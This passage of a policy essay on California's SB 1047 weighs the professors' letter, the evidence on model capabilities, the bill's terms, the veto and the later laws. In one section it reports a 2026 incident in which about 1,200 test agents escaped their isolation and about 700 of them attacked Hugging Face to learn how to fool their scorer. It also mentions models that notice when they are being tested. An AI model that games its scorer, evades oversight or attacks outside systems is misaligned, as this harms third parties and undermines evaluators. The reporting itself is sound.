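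| Anthropic | May 2025 | Stronger safeguards added to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them |
| Google | By June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro past an early warning threshold for help with major cyberattacks |

Anthropic's two entries are the most revealing. In February the company predicted that its next model might significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In May it released the model and could no longer rule this out. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

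These ratings are limited because the companies graded their own models on scales that do not match. "Could not rule out" expresses uncertainty and does not prove that a model can help make a weapon. Growing a virus in a laboratory also takes much more than answering questions better than a virologist. Bommasani and colleagues noted that experts still disagreed widely, with some expecting large-scale harm within months and others thinking it decades away.

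The report also supports part of Lofgren's case. Ten months after she called the science of testing immature, Bommasani and colleagues described the available techniques as "nascent and ad hoc". They also pointed out a problem she had not raised: models could often detect that they were being tested, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do once in use.

The signers were therefore right that the evidence of danger would be stronger within a year, but that evidence does not settle whether rejecting the bill was a mistake. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without SB 1047, which an opponent could take as a sign that companies would act responsibly on their own. A supporter could answer that one company's caution does not bind the others. Bommasani and colleagues did not take a position on any particular bill.

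### Hacking tests in 2026

"Within years" is a looser forecast. The signers wrote that catastrophic *risks* could emerge in that time, and a dangerous capability, such as being able to break into a practice network, is enough for a risk to emerge. If a model breaks into a real company, that is an incident. It becomes a critical harm only if the damage is on the scale that SB 1047 required and the model played one of the roles the bill specified.

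The clearest evidence on capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small and weakly defended network.

AISI then built harder networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the two OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security controls than the one in April, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

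Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The change from no successes to all successes looks like the kind of jump that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about, since a run counts as a success only if the model takes over the network. A finer score, such as the number of steps completed, might show steadier progress. But a takeover would harm a company even if the model's progress had been steady.

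AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. In one respect this makes them a better check on the letter, because the signers had forecast what could happen "without appropriate precautions", and a model with its safeguards off is close to that condition. The models also had an easier task because nobody was defending the network and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start.

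AISI believes its results support giving both Astra models OpenAI's highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

The security company Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that attackers using the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws. However, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion (52% against 51%).

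Safeguards had improved too. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement gives some support to the signers' assumption that precautions can work, but about one in twelve of these attempts still succeeded, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

These results largely confirm the forecast for cyberattacks. Less than 28 months after the letter, models could take over a reasonably well-protected network by themselves. The results don't prove that a model could black out a city, since people usually monitor important networks, and skill at hacking is weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

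### The attack on Hugging Face

By then, models had also broken into a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and published an account of the incident.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Because there was so much material, METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it,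 and they warned that those agents were often unreliable.

The signers' warning about agents acting without human direction had been one of the letter's more speculative passages. In this case, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without being told to, and METR found that they did so even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The attack was serious but fell far short of a critical harm. METR's account describes no deaths and no damage on the scale of $500 million. If the models were large and expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the Attorney General as a safety incident.

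These agents were taking a hacking test, so a sceptic can fairly say it is no surprise that they hacked something. The incident is still worrying because they were trying to get a better score, with no wish to cause a disaster and no terrorist or malicious user involved. It fits Stuart Russell's old warning about badly specified objectives.

### A hard case: theft through an AI tool

Even a vast loss can be hard to classify. Suppose thieves steal $2 billion, four times the bill's $500 million threshold, from a cryptocurrency exchange. They prepare mostly without AI, but in the last step they hijack one of the exchange's own AI tools to move the money.

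The model's developer could say that the tool was only a weak point in the victim's defences, like a badly guarded password. But if the thieves could not have moved the money without it, the tool was essential to the theft, even though every other step was old-fashioned.

However large the loss, the Attorney General would first have had to show under SB 1047 that the tool ran on a model large enough for the bill to cover, and that the model had caused or materially enabled the harm.

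The theft would then have had to fit one of the bill's categories. The cyberattack category required an attack on critical infrastructure, and lawyers could dispute whether a cryptocurrency exchange qualifies. It also required a model to have carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. The category for models acting with little human supervision would fit poorly if the thieves directed the tool throughout. That would leave the clause on other grave harms to public safety, and a court would have had to decide whether a purely financial loss was comparable to the bill's other examples.

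Even if the theft had qualified, the bill's safety duties might not have prevented it. They applied to the company that developed the model, but the weakness was in the exchange's own tool. A developer could have tested its model thoroughly for dangerous hacking skills and still had no control over how an overseas exchange connected that model to its customers' money.

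## Whether the bill was a bare minimum

The four professors argued that SB 1047 required very little, and they supported this with five statements about its contents. The claim matters because a reader could accept everything they wrote about the danger and still think the bill too burdensome for the protection it offered. The table compares each statement with the 3 July text, which was current when they wrote, and with the text the legislature passed after the 15 August amendments.

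| Statement in the letter | Text on 7 August | Text as passed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licensing regime | No licence, though developers would file papers with a new state division that could charge fees | No licence and no new division | True of both |
| No permission before training or release | Duties before both, but no agency approval | The same | True of both |
| Companies assess the risks themselves | Yes, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Yes, with the audits from 2026 | True but incomplete |
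| No strict liability for a catastrophe | Liability only for breaking the bill's duties | The same, under a softer standard | True of both |
| Only models that cost over $100 million | Also heavily fine-tuned versions of such models, with no minimum spending on the fine-tuning | The same, if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Nearly true |

The statement about permission would have been less reassuring in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a draft that, from 2028, would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The letter's wording would still have been literally true, because the auditor would not have been a government agency, but this might have made little practical difference to a company waiting for its certificate. The successive drafts in CalMatters'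 *SB 1047* (2024) show that by 3 July legislators had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit.

Both texts forbade unreasonably risky releases, even though neither required developers to get permission first. But the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that developers had up to 30 days after release to submit the certificate of compliance, so the state might not have seen a developer's account of the risks until the public already had the model.

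The signers were right that the bill did not impose strict liability, since a catastrophe alone would not have made a company liable. But some of the bill's duties did not depend on care. A developer that could not shut down its own model would have violated the bill no matter how hard it had tried to make shutdown possible. Both texts also left other laws in place. California already applies strict liability to defective products, and if a court had decided that an AI model was a defective product, SB 1047 would not have protected the developer.

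The $100 million statement was the least exact. The July text also covered fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, or $3 million if computing later became ten times cheaper.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" and claimed that it covered fine-tuning regardless of the training cost. The firm had a point about the July text, although very few companies in 2024 could have used enough computing power on fine-tuning to be covered. The amended text set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, which was much lower than $100 million but still protected the small companies that the signers had been trying to reassure.

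### Who would check the companies' assessments

The letter did not mention audits, although both texts required them. Under the California Legislature's final text, an auditor would have reported on the developer's steps to comply, any violations, and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety had real power. The auditor could not have stopped a release. But the audited duties included taking reasonable care, so a conscientious auditor would have had to form some view of whether the developer's tests were good enough.

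"Self-assessments" therefore fairly described how a company would decide whether to release a model, but not the whole system, which also included audits. By leaving the audits out, the signers made the bill sound lighter and weaker than it was. The amendments made the signers' description less accurate because they made the bill stricter on this point.

### Europe and China

The signers also wrote that SB 1047 was less restrictive than "similar" rules in Europe and China. The European Union's AI Act had been in force for six days, but its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, would not apply until August 2025.

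The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used about that many. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and restrict its sale or order its withdrawal.

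SB 1047's maximum fines would have been much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue and a model that used $200 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at $20 million. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which for this company is $1.5 billion. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek damages, so the company could have owed much more than $20 million after a disaster.

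NetChoice and its allies told Newsom that some of SB 1047's mandates exceeded even those of the EU Act, and they were also right. The Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor every year or to be able to shut their models down, though it does require something like a stop button for certain high-risk uses of AI. It also does not require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model. These few heavier duties are compatible with the claim that SB 1047 was lighter than the Act overall.

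Unlike the professors, NetChoice treated alignment with Europe as a reason to reject the bill. It cited an EU official, Gerard de Graaf, as calling SB 1047 essential to aligning California's policy with Europe's.

China's rules on release were stricter than SB 1047's. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies have needed official approval before launching a chatbot, which SB 1047 did not require.

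The signers were right that China was more restrictive, but calling its rules "similar" to SB 1047 was a stretch. The Chinese rules mostly govern what a chatbot tells people, and they require its output to reflect "core socialist values". They also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a model with dangerous hacking skills and keep it in-house without being covered, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training.

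### Sandwich shops and negligence

The line about sandwich shops and hairdressers is accurate if "regulations" means rules written for a particular trade. A sandwich shop in California needs a health permit and gets inspected, and in August 2024 the state had no comparable rules for advanced AI models. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that negligence law already required AI companies, like everyone else, to take reasonable care.

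Brookings concludes that SB 1047 largely clarified an existing duty, and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide sympathetic to the bill, makes the same argument. This is hard to reconcile with the professors' line that AI was less regulated than sandwich shops or hairdressers. If developers already had the main duty, the gap in regulation was smaller than the professors implied, but if the comparison was right, the bill did more than clarify.

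The two arguments are easier to reconcile once one considers when each kind of law applies. Negligence law mostly applies after someone has suffered harm, identified the company responsible and sued. A health inspector can close a dirty kitchen before anyone falls ill. SB 1047 would have brought AI regulation closer to the kitchen rules by requiring written plans, tests and audits. Those requirements accounted for most of the bill's value and most of its burden. The "clarifies" argument therefore understates what the bill would have done, much as the letter did by not mentioning audits.

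### The case that the bill was heavy

Some of the most alarming claims about SB 1047 were wrong. The startup incubator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. The July text required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Brookings explains that California courts can convict people of perjury only if they knew their statement was false. The legislature removed the perjury clause anyway, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that false statements to the authorities would bring only civil penalties.

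Other complaints survive a careful reading of the text.

#### A vague standard

Researchers at Caltech objected that it was "virtually impossible" to give the degree of certainty they thought the bill demanded. Brookings agrees that nobody could give that much certainty, but replies that the bill's July standard, reasonable assurance, did not require it. Developers might still have been unsure what the standard did require.

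Courts were more familiar with reasonable care, the later standard, but a judge cannot learn from centuries of cases about drivers and surgeons how many weeks a careful company spends testing a model for knowledge of bioweapons. Lofgren and Eshoo said the amendments added "flexibility and clarity" but still found "substantial problems" in how the bill worked.

Supporters could correctly answer that negligence law already left developers with the same uncertainty, and that the bill's four factors for judging care reduced it a little. But under negligence law, a company might never have to defend its testing in court. SB 1047 would have made it write down its methods, pay someone to audit them and send the Attorney General a signed statement every year.

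#### Other people's modifications

The best evidence for this complaint comes from the Assembly committee, which supported the bill. Under the committee's draft, the original developer remained responsible for modified copies of its model until someone else had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model.

People can change a model with far less data than it took to train it. According to leaked figures that the committee cited but called possibly unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI advised that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of the original training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes.

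The reply is that the bill required developers to guard against unreasonable risks, not to provide a guarantee. It covered only harms that the developer's own actions had caused or materially enabled. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model. If so, the developer would not have been liable.

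The amendments may also have accidentally made the bill lighter than its critics or supporters seem to have realised. The final text defines modified copies to include those fine-tuned below the computing threshold at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out every copy fine-tuned for less, which would be nearly all of them. The drafters probably meant the opposite, and a court might have read the clause that way or held that the original model had enabled the harm. The developer would also still have had to test for the risks of later modification.

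#### The shutdown duty

Bengio told Li that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, but Brookings shows that the bill's wording at the time was less clear. It applied to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but also to "a covered model", without requiring the developer to control it.

Bengio's reading was still the better one, since the bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative. But Li had some excuse for hers, and the legislature later added the missing words. It also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, a sensible worry if a hospital or power company depends on the model.

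A less-noticed part of the duty required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model, if the customer had rented enough computing power to train a covered model. This affected cloud companies that might never have built an advanced model themselves.

#### Open models

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, complained of "undue burdens" on open-source development and predicted that startups would rely more on proprietary systems. Supporters answered that the bill did not ban open models and put no safety duties on people who merely downloaded them.

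That answer leaves out the developer's position. A company can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards and cut off a dangerous customer when it runs a model on its own servers, but not after it publishes the model's weights. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could help someone cause mass casualties, reasonable care might have meant not publishing its weights.

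Brookings concedes that the bill would have made open release harder where a jury thought it careless, although negligence law might have had the same effect. SB 1047 could therefore have heavily burdened companies such as Meta, which published the weights of its largest models, as soon as their models became dangerous. Bengio and the other signers would presumably have wanted this, but it means that "remarkably light-touch" describes the bill's effect on closed models better than its effect on open ones.

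#### Enforcement before harm

Under the July text, a developer that missed an incident-reporting deadline could have been fined up to 10% of its model's computing cost, even if no one was harmed. NetChoice and other opponents disliked this kind of liability, and the amendments limited such fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Brookings calls this the most significant change to the bill, attributes it to a request from Anthropic, and thinks it greatly weakened the bill's protections.

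However, Brookings overstates the limit when it writes that the Attorney General could now sue only after a critical harm or when one was imminent. The final text puts that kind of condition on fines but not on injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it). The blogger Zvi reads it the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*, where he writes that a careless developer that had caused no disaster would have faced "only injunctive relief".

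The July text let courts grant injunctions against developers only when a model had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. The state could have fined a careless developer early but not obtained an order against it. The amendments partly reversed this by letting the state ask a judge to block a dangerous release but not collect a fine until something went wrong. A company about to launch a product might well fear the order more than the fine. The legislature therefore weakened deterrence but arguably gave the state a better tool for preventing a particular disaster.

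### Which text was the minimum?

If the professors meant that the whole July text was the "bare minimum", the August amendments took the bill below that minimum. Bengio and Hinton still remained on the sponsors' list of supporters until the veto.

Bengio used the phrase again in his Fortune article of 15 August, the day of the amendments. The amended text did not appear until 19 August, so he had probably written about the old one, and the article is weak evidence of what he thought of the new one. But he also hoped for further amendments, which would make little sense if he thought every clause was essential.

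The minimum more likely meant a set of core duties. This reading fits the letter's wording, since Bengio and colleagues wrote that the bill "outlines" the minimum and warned against striking out its "basic measures". It also fits an earlier use of the phrase. In June, seven weeks before the letter, the Assembly committee wrote that basic risk assessments and a ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe were "the bare minimum that Californians should expect".

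On that reading, the amended bill qualifies as a bare minimum. It kept the testing, the safeguards, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the protection for whistleblowers, but it lost some of the pressure on companies to comply. One could argue that a duty is not the same without an early fine, and Brookings comes close to that view.

The signers never listed the basic measures, so nobody could tell which amendment would have cut the bill below the minimum, and supporters could keep calling the bill the minimum as it changed. The phrase worked well as a warning to legislators who were considering further cuts, but as a technical judgment it was too vague to check. The five specific statements beside it were much more useful to readers who wanted to know what the bill did.

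### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have since enacted narrower laws. California's SB 53, also by Wiener, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027.

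| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10^26 operations and, for most duties, yearly revenue over $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
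| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

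SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which SB 1047 did not require.

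Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could give a novice serious help with a pathogen. SB 1047 would have forbidden release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's own policy was. Under SB 53, releasing the model breaks the law if the company's framework commits it to holding such models back. Otherwise, the company can release the model as long as it publishes an honest summary of what it found.

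This gives companies a reason to promise less, although their frameworks would be public and a vague one might embarrass them. The fine is also small. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, $1 million is 0.5% of the cost, whereas SB 1047 allowed 10%. But SB 53 is stricter in that California can impose its fines before anyone has suffered harm, a power the August amendments had removed from SB 1047.

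Legislators in California and New York considered stricter rules than they enacted. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 draft required third-party assessments but had no shutdown requirement. The final California law requires neither. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Later amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

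The revenue test also creates an exemption that SB 1047 did not have. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train one of the world's most powerful models and still be exempt from most of SB 53's duties, including publishing a safety framework.

Neither California's law nor New York's meets the standard the Assembly committee set in June 2024, because neither forbids a company to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If the four professors considered that ban part of the bare minimum, both laws fall short of it.

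## The votes, the veto and the laws that followed

The signers asked California to enact SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Their letters could still have had some effect, for instance by winning votes, limiting the amendments or making a later law easier to pass. In each case, the events after the letters are easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell whether the letters caused them.

### What the votes can show

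Legislators supported the bill strongly before the professors wrote. A Senate committee approved it 5 to 0 on 16 May 2024, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). All five votes came from Democrats, and the committee's two Republicans did not vote. The full Senate passed the bill five days later.

| Floor vote | Yes | No | Seats with no recorded vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
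| Senate, 21 May (before the four-author letter) | 32 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Assembly, 28 August (after it) | 48 | 16 | 16 | 41 |
| Senate, 29 August (after it) | 30 | 9 | 1 | 21 |

Only the Senate held floor votes both before and after the letter, and the bill's share of the votes cast there fell from 97% to 77%. The letter is unlikely to have driven senators away, but the vote totals can't separate its effect from other influences. Between the two votes, legislators softened the bill, which should have helped it, but Fei-Fei Li and eight members of Congress came out against it. The letter also had little opposition to overcome in the Senate, where only one senator had voted no in May.

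The Assembly held no floor vote before the letter, so the 48 yes votes cannot show whether the letter persuaded anyone. If eight of those members would otherwise have withheld their votes, the letter decided the outcome, because the bill would have fallen one vote short without it.

The letter may instead have discouraged deeper cuts to the bill. The professors had warned legislators not to remove its basic measures, and most of those measures survived the August amendments. But Wiener had his own reasons to protect the core of his bill.

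Better evidence would be a legislator who had doubted the bill saying in a hearing or debate that the scientists had persuaded them. Wiener often cited the scientists, but he wrote the bill and needed no persuading. One signer's reputation did matter in Sacramento the following year. In its July 2025 analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered critics who thought the evidence of danger too limited by quoting the International AI Safety Report, a long scientific review led by Bengio, whom it introduced as one of the "godfathers of AI". However, the committee was relying on that review, not on the letter.

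Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. That is 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than SB 1047 had received, so these margins did not make the bill safe from a veto.

### The veto message

Newsom accepted much of the professors' case, as a comparison of his veto message with their letter shows.

| The professors' position | Newsom's position |
|---|---|
| The danger justifies acting now | Agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe |
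| Voluntary promises are not enough | Agreed that safety protocols "must be adopted", with enforceable consequences for bad actors |
| California should act if Congress does not | Agreed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", if based on evidence |
| The bill asks little of companies | Disagreed, calling its standards "stringent" |
| The most expensive models are the ones to regulate (assumed, not argued) | Disagreed |

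This agreement does not show that the letter persuaded Newsom, because he had already ordered state agencies to study AI threats to critical infrastructure in September 2023, eleven months before the professors wrote it.

He objected mainly that a model's size and cost are poor measures of its danger. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a "false sense of security". For example, a $5 million model built to design proteins might be more useful to a bioterrorist than a $200 million chatbot, but SB 1047 would have covered only the chatbot. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

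The point about small models is a good one, but it supports a wider law rather than no law. The point about settings is weaker. A company may sell a chatbot for writing emails, and a terrorist can ask the same chatbot about pathogens. Judging a model by where customers use it works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but would probably miss the misuse SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Newsom wanted the state to consider "actual risks" instead of size, but somebody has to test a model to find out what those risks are. SB 1047 used size and cost to decide which developers had to test their models.

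Wiener replied that Newsom contradicted himself by criticizing the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a bad measure can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. In the press release from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked a basis in evidence, because leading AI minds had crafted it. This doesn't answer Newsom, because eminent people can support a bill without good evidence for it. Hinton and Bengio's endorsement, which dated from the day Wiener introduced the bill, also doesn't show that they crafted it.

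Wiener's other complaint was more practical. He said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

### Newsom chose different experts

In the month he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three people to report on how California should govern AI: Li; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of Berkeley's computing college. Senator Scott Wiener's September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, quotes their assignment, which included an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of advanced models. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for lacking almost exactly this kind of analysis.

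Newsom had conflicting advice from eminent scientists, so his veto was not a rejection of scientific advice. He declined to follow Hinton and Bengio on the bill and gave Li, one of its best-known critics, a leading role in deciding what should come next. That doesn't mean Li talked him into the veto. One of her complaints, that the bill's cost threshold was arbitrary, resembles his, but her main concern was open models, which he did not mention.

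The wider group was more mixed. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, list Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley among the senior advisers. He had signed the open letter asking for a veto, as had Ion Stoica, one of the 24 people who reviewed the draft. But Bengio and Lessig also reviewed it, which probably gave them a more direct route into state policy than signing letters had, though the writers decide which comments to act on.

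Some principles in the finished report, published in June 2025, conflicted with arguments made against SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence for policy includes prediction, modelling and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already happened. This undercuts the complaint by NetChoice and its allies that the dangers were "entirely theoretical". Newsom had asked for a more scientific approach than SB 1047's, but his experts also called thresholds such as computing power "often imperfect but necessary tools", which suggests that such an approach might still need a crude cut-off.

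### From the report to SB 53

When the report appeared, the Governor of California (2025) thanked the academics who had "responded to my call". Wiener then expanded SB 53, a bill he already had before the legislature, to include the report's ideas about transparency. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The Assembly committee described the expanded bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations and called it "light-touch", the term the professors had used for the much stricter SB 1047.

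Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so he no longer treated regulation by size as unacceptable. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a crude threshold mattered less in a law that mainly required companies to publish information. A company loses much less if the state wrongly makes it write a report than if the state wrongly blocks its product.

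The link between the veto, the report and SB 53 is therefore well documented. The case for including the professors' letter is much weaker, because SB 1047 had easily passed the Senate before they wrote it and might have reached Newsom without it. Another bill was also likely whatever the experts concluded, because the sponsors promised on the day of the veto to keep working for AI safety legislation, and two of the three went on to sponsor SB 53. The report probably influenced what that bill contained more than whether it existed.

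In 2024 Wiener had relied on the scientists who backed his bill, but his 2025 release emphasised that SB 53 followed the advice of "some of the world's leading AI experts", meaning the ones Newsom had chosen. This appeal was shrewder because Newsom could hardly dismiss his own advisers.

In the same release, Stuart Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53 and repeated the 2024 letter's comparison with sandwich shops. His comment shows that at least one of the four still thought a weaker law was worth having, but he was one of several supporters quoted, and Newsom had other reasons to sign a bill based on his own experts' report.

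### The professors' letter for SB 813

In April 2025, before the California Report was finished, all four professors signed another letter to California lawmakers, supporting State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, a bill on independent assessments of AI. The nonprofit Fathom (2025) published the letter, which had 21 signers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studies how law can govern AI.

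The early version of SB 813 worked very differently from SB 1047. The Attorney General would accredit independent organisations, whose experts would write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would receive "certain legal protections" under state law.

The signers praised the scheme for being "entirely voluntary", which seems odd coming from the four professors. Eight months earlier, they had written that nobody could rely on voluntary promises when companies had such strong incentives to break them. The best defence is that SB 813 would have changed the incentives. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits over its model to cost $30 million, and certification would halve that. It would then be worth paying up to $15 million to meet the standards, even if the company cared nothing for safety. But some of the saving could come from making it harder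 for people the model had harmed to win compensation.

The tone had also changed from the 2024 letter, which opened with severe risks. The new letter referred to "real-world harm to persons and property" and stressed that the framework was evidence-based and would preserve innovation. Newsom had found these qualities missing from SB 1047, though the signers did not mention the veto and may have had other reasons for emphasizing them. They also acknowledged that they might disagree about other AI policies. A milder proposal could attract a broader group, and Decoded reported that the narrower bills of 2025 were gaining support from opponents of SB 1047.

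SB 813 took another 17 months to become law and changed a good deal in that time. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the bill as it stood in June 2026 would have created a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic compliance with the law and one for developers that wanted to show they went well beyond it. The committee's summary no longer lists special legal protections for developers who took part. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

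Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The final SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them for creating a California-only regime.

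But the California laws did not require AI companies to use these auditors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to hire one every year from January 2026. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 requiring major developers to have yearly independent audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

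The professors supported SB 813 early, and it passed. But it's hard to credit them with its passage, because the final law differed greatly from the scheme they had praised. Newsom attributed his decision to "recent incidents", which had happened long after they wrote.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". That is more than ten times the 113 signatures reported for the 2024 employees' statement. The two statements also differed in what they asked for and in what people risked by signing.

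The 2024 signers wanted Newsom to sign a particular bill. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the 2026 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing AI progress. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. People who disagree about whether or when to slow down could still agree that having the option would be useful.

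In 2024, 37 employees contradicted their companies' position on SB 1047. The 2026 signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their signatures probably made signing less risky for junior researchers, so each ordinary signature is weaker evidence of strong conviction. The leaders' own signatures matter because these people help decide how fast their companies go. They also had a commercial reason to prefer a common rule. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, but it loses much less if everyone has to slow down.

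The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Nolan, the attack seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. That alarm is a more obvious explanation for the jump in signatures than the example of the 2024 letters, although some people may have signed both.

### Newsom returns to parts of SB 1047

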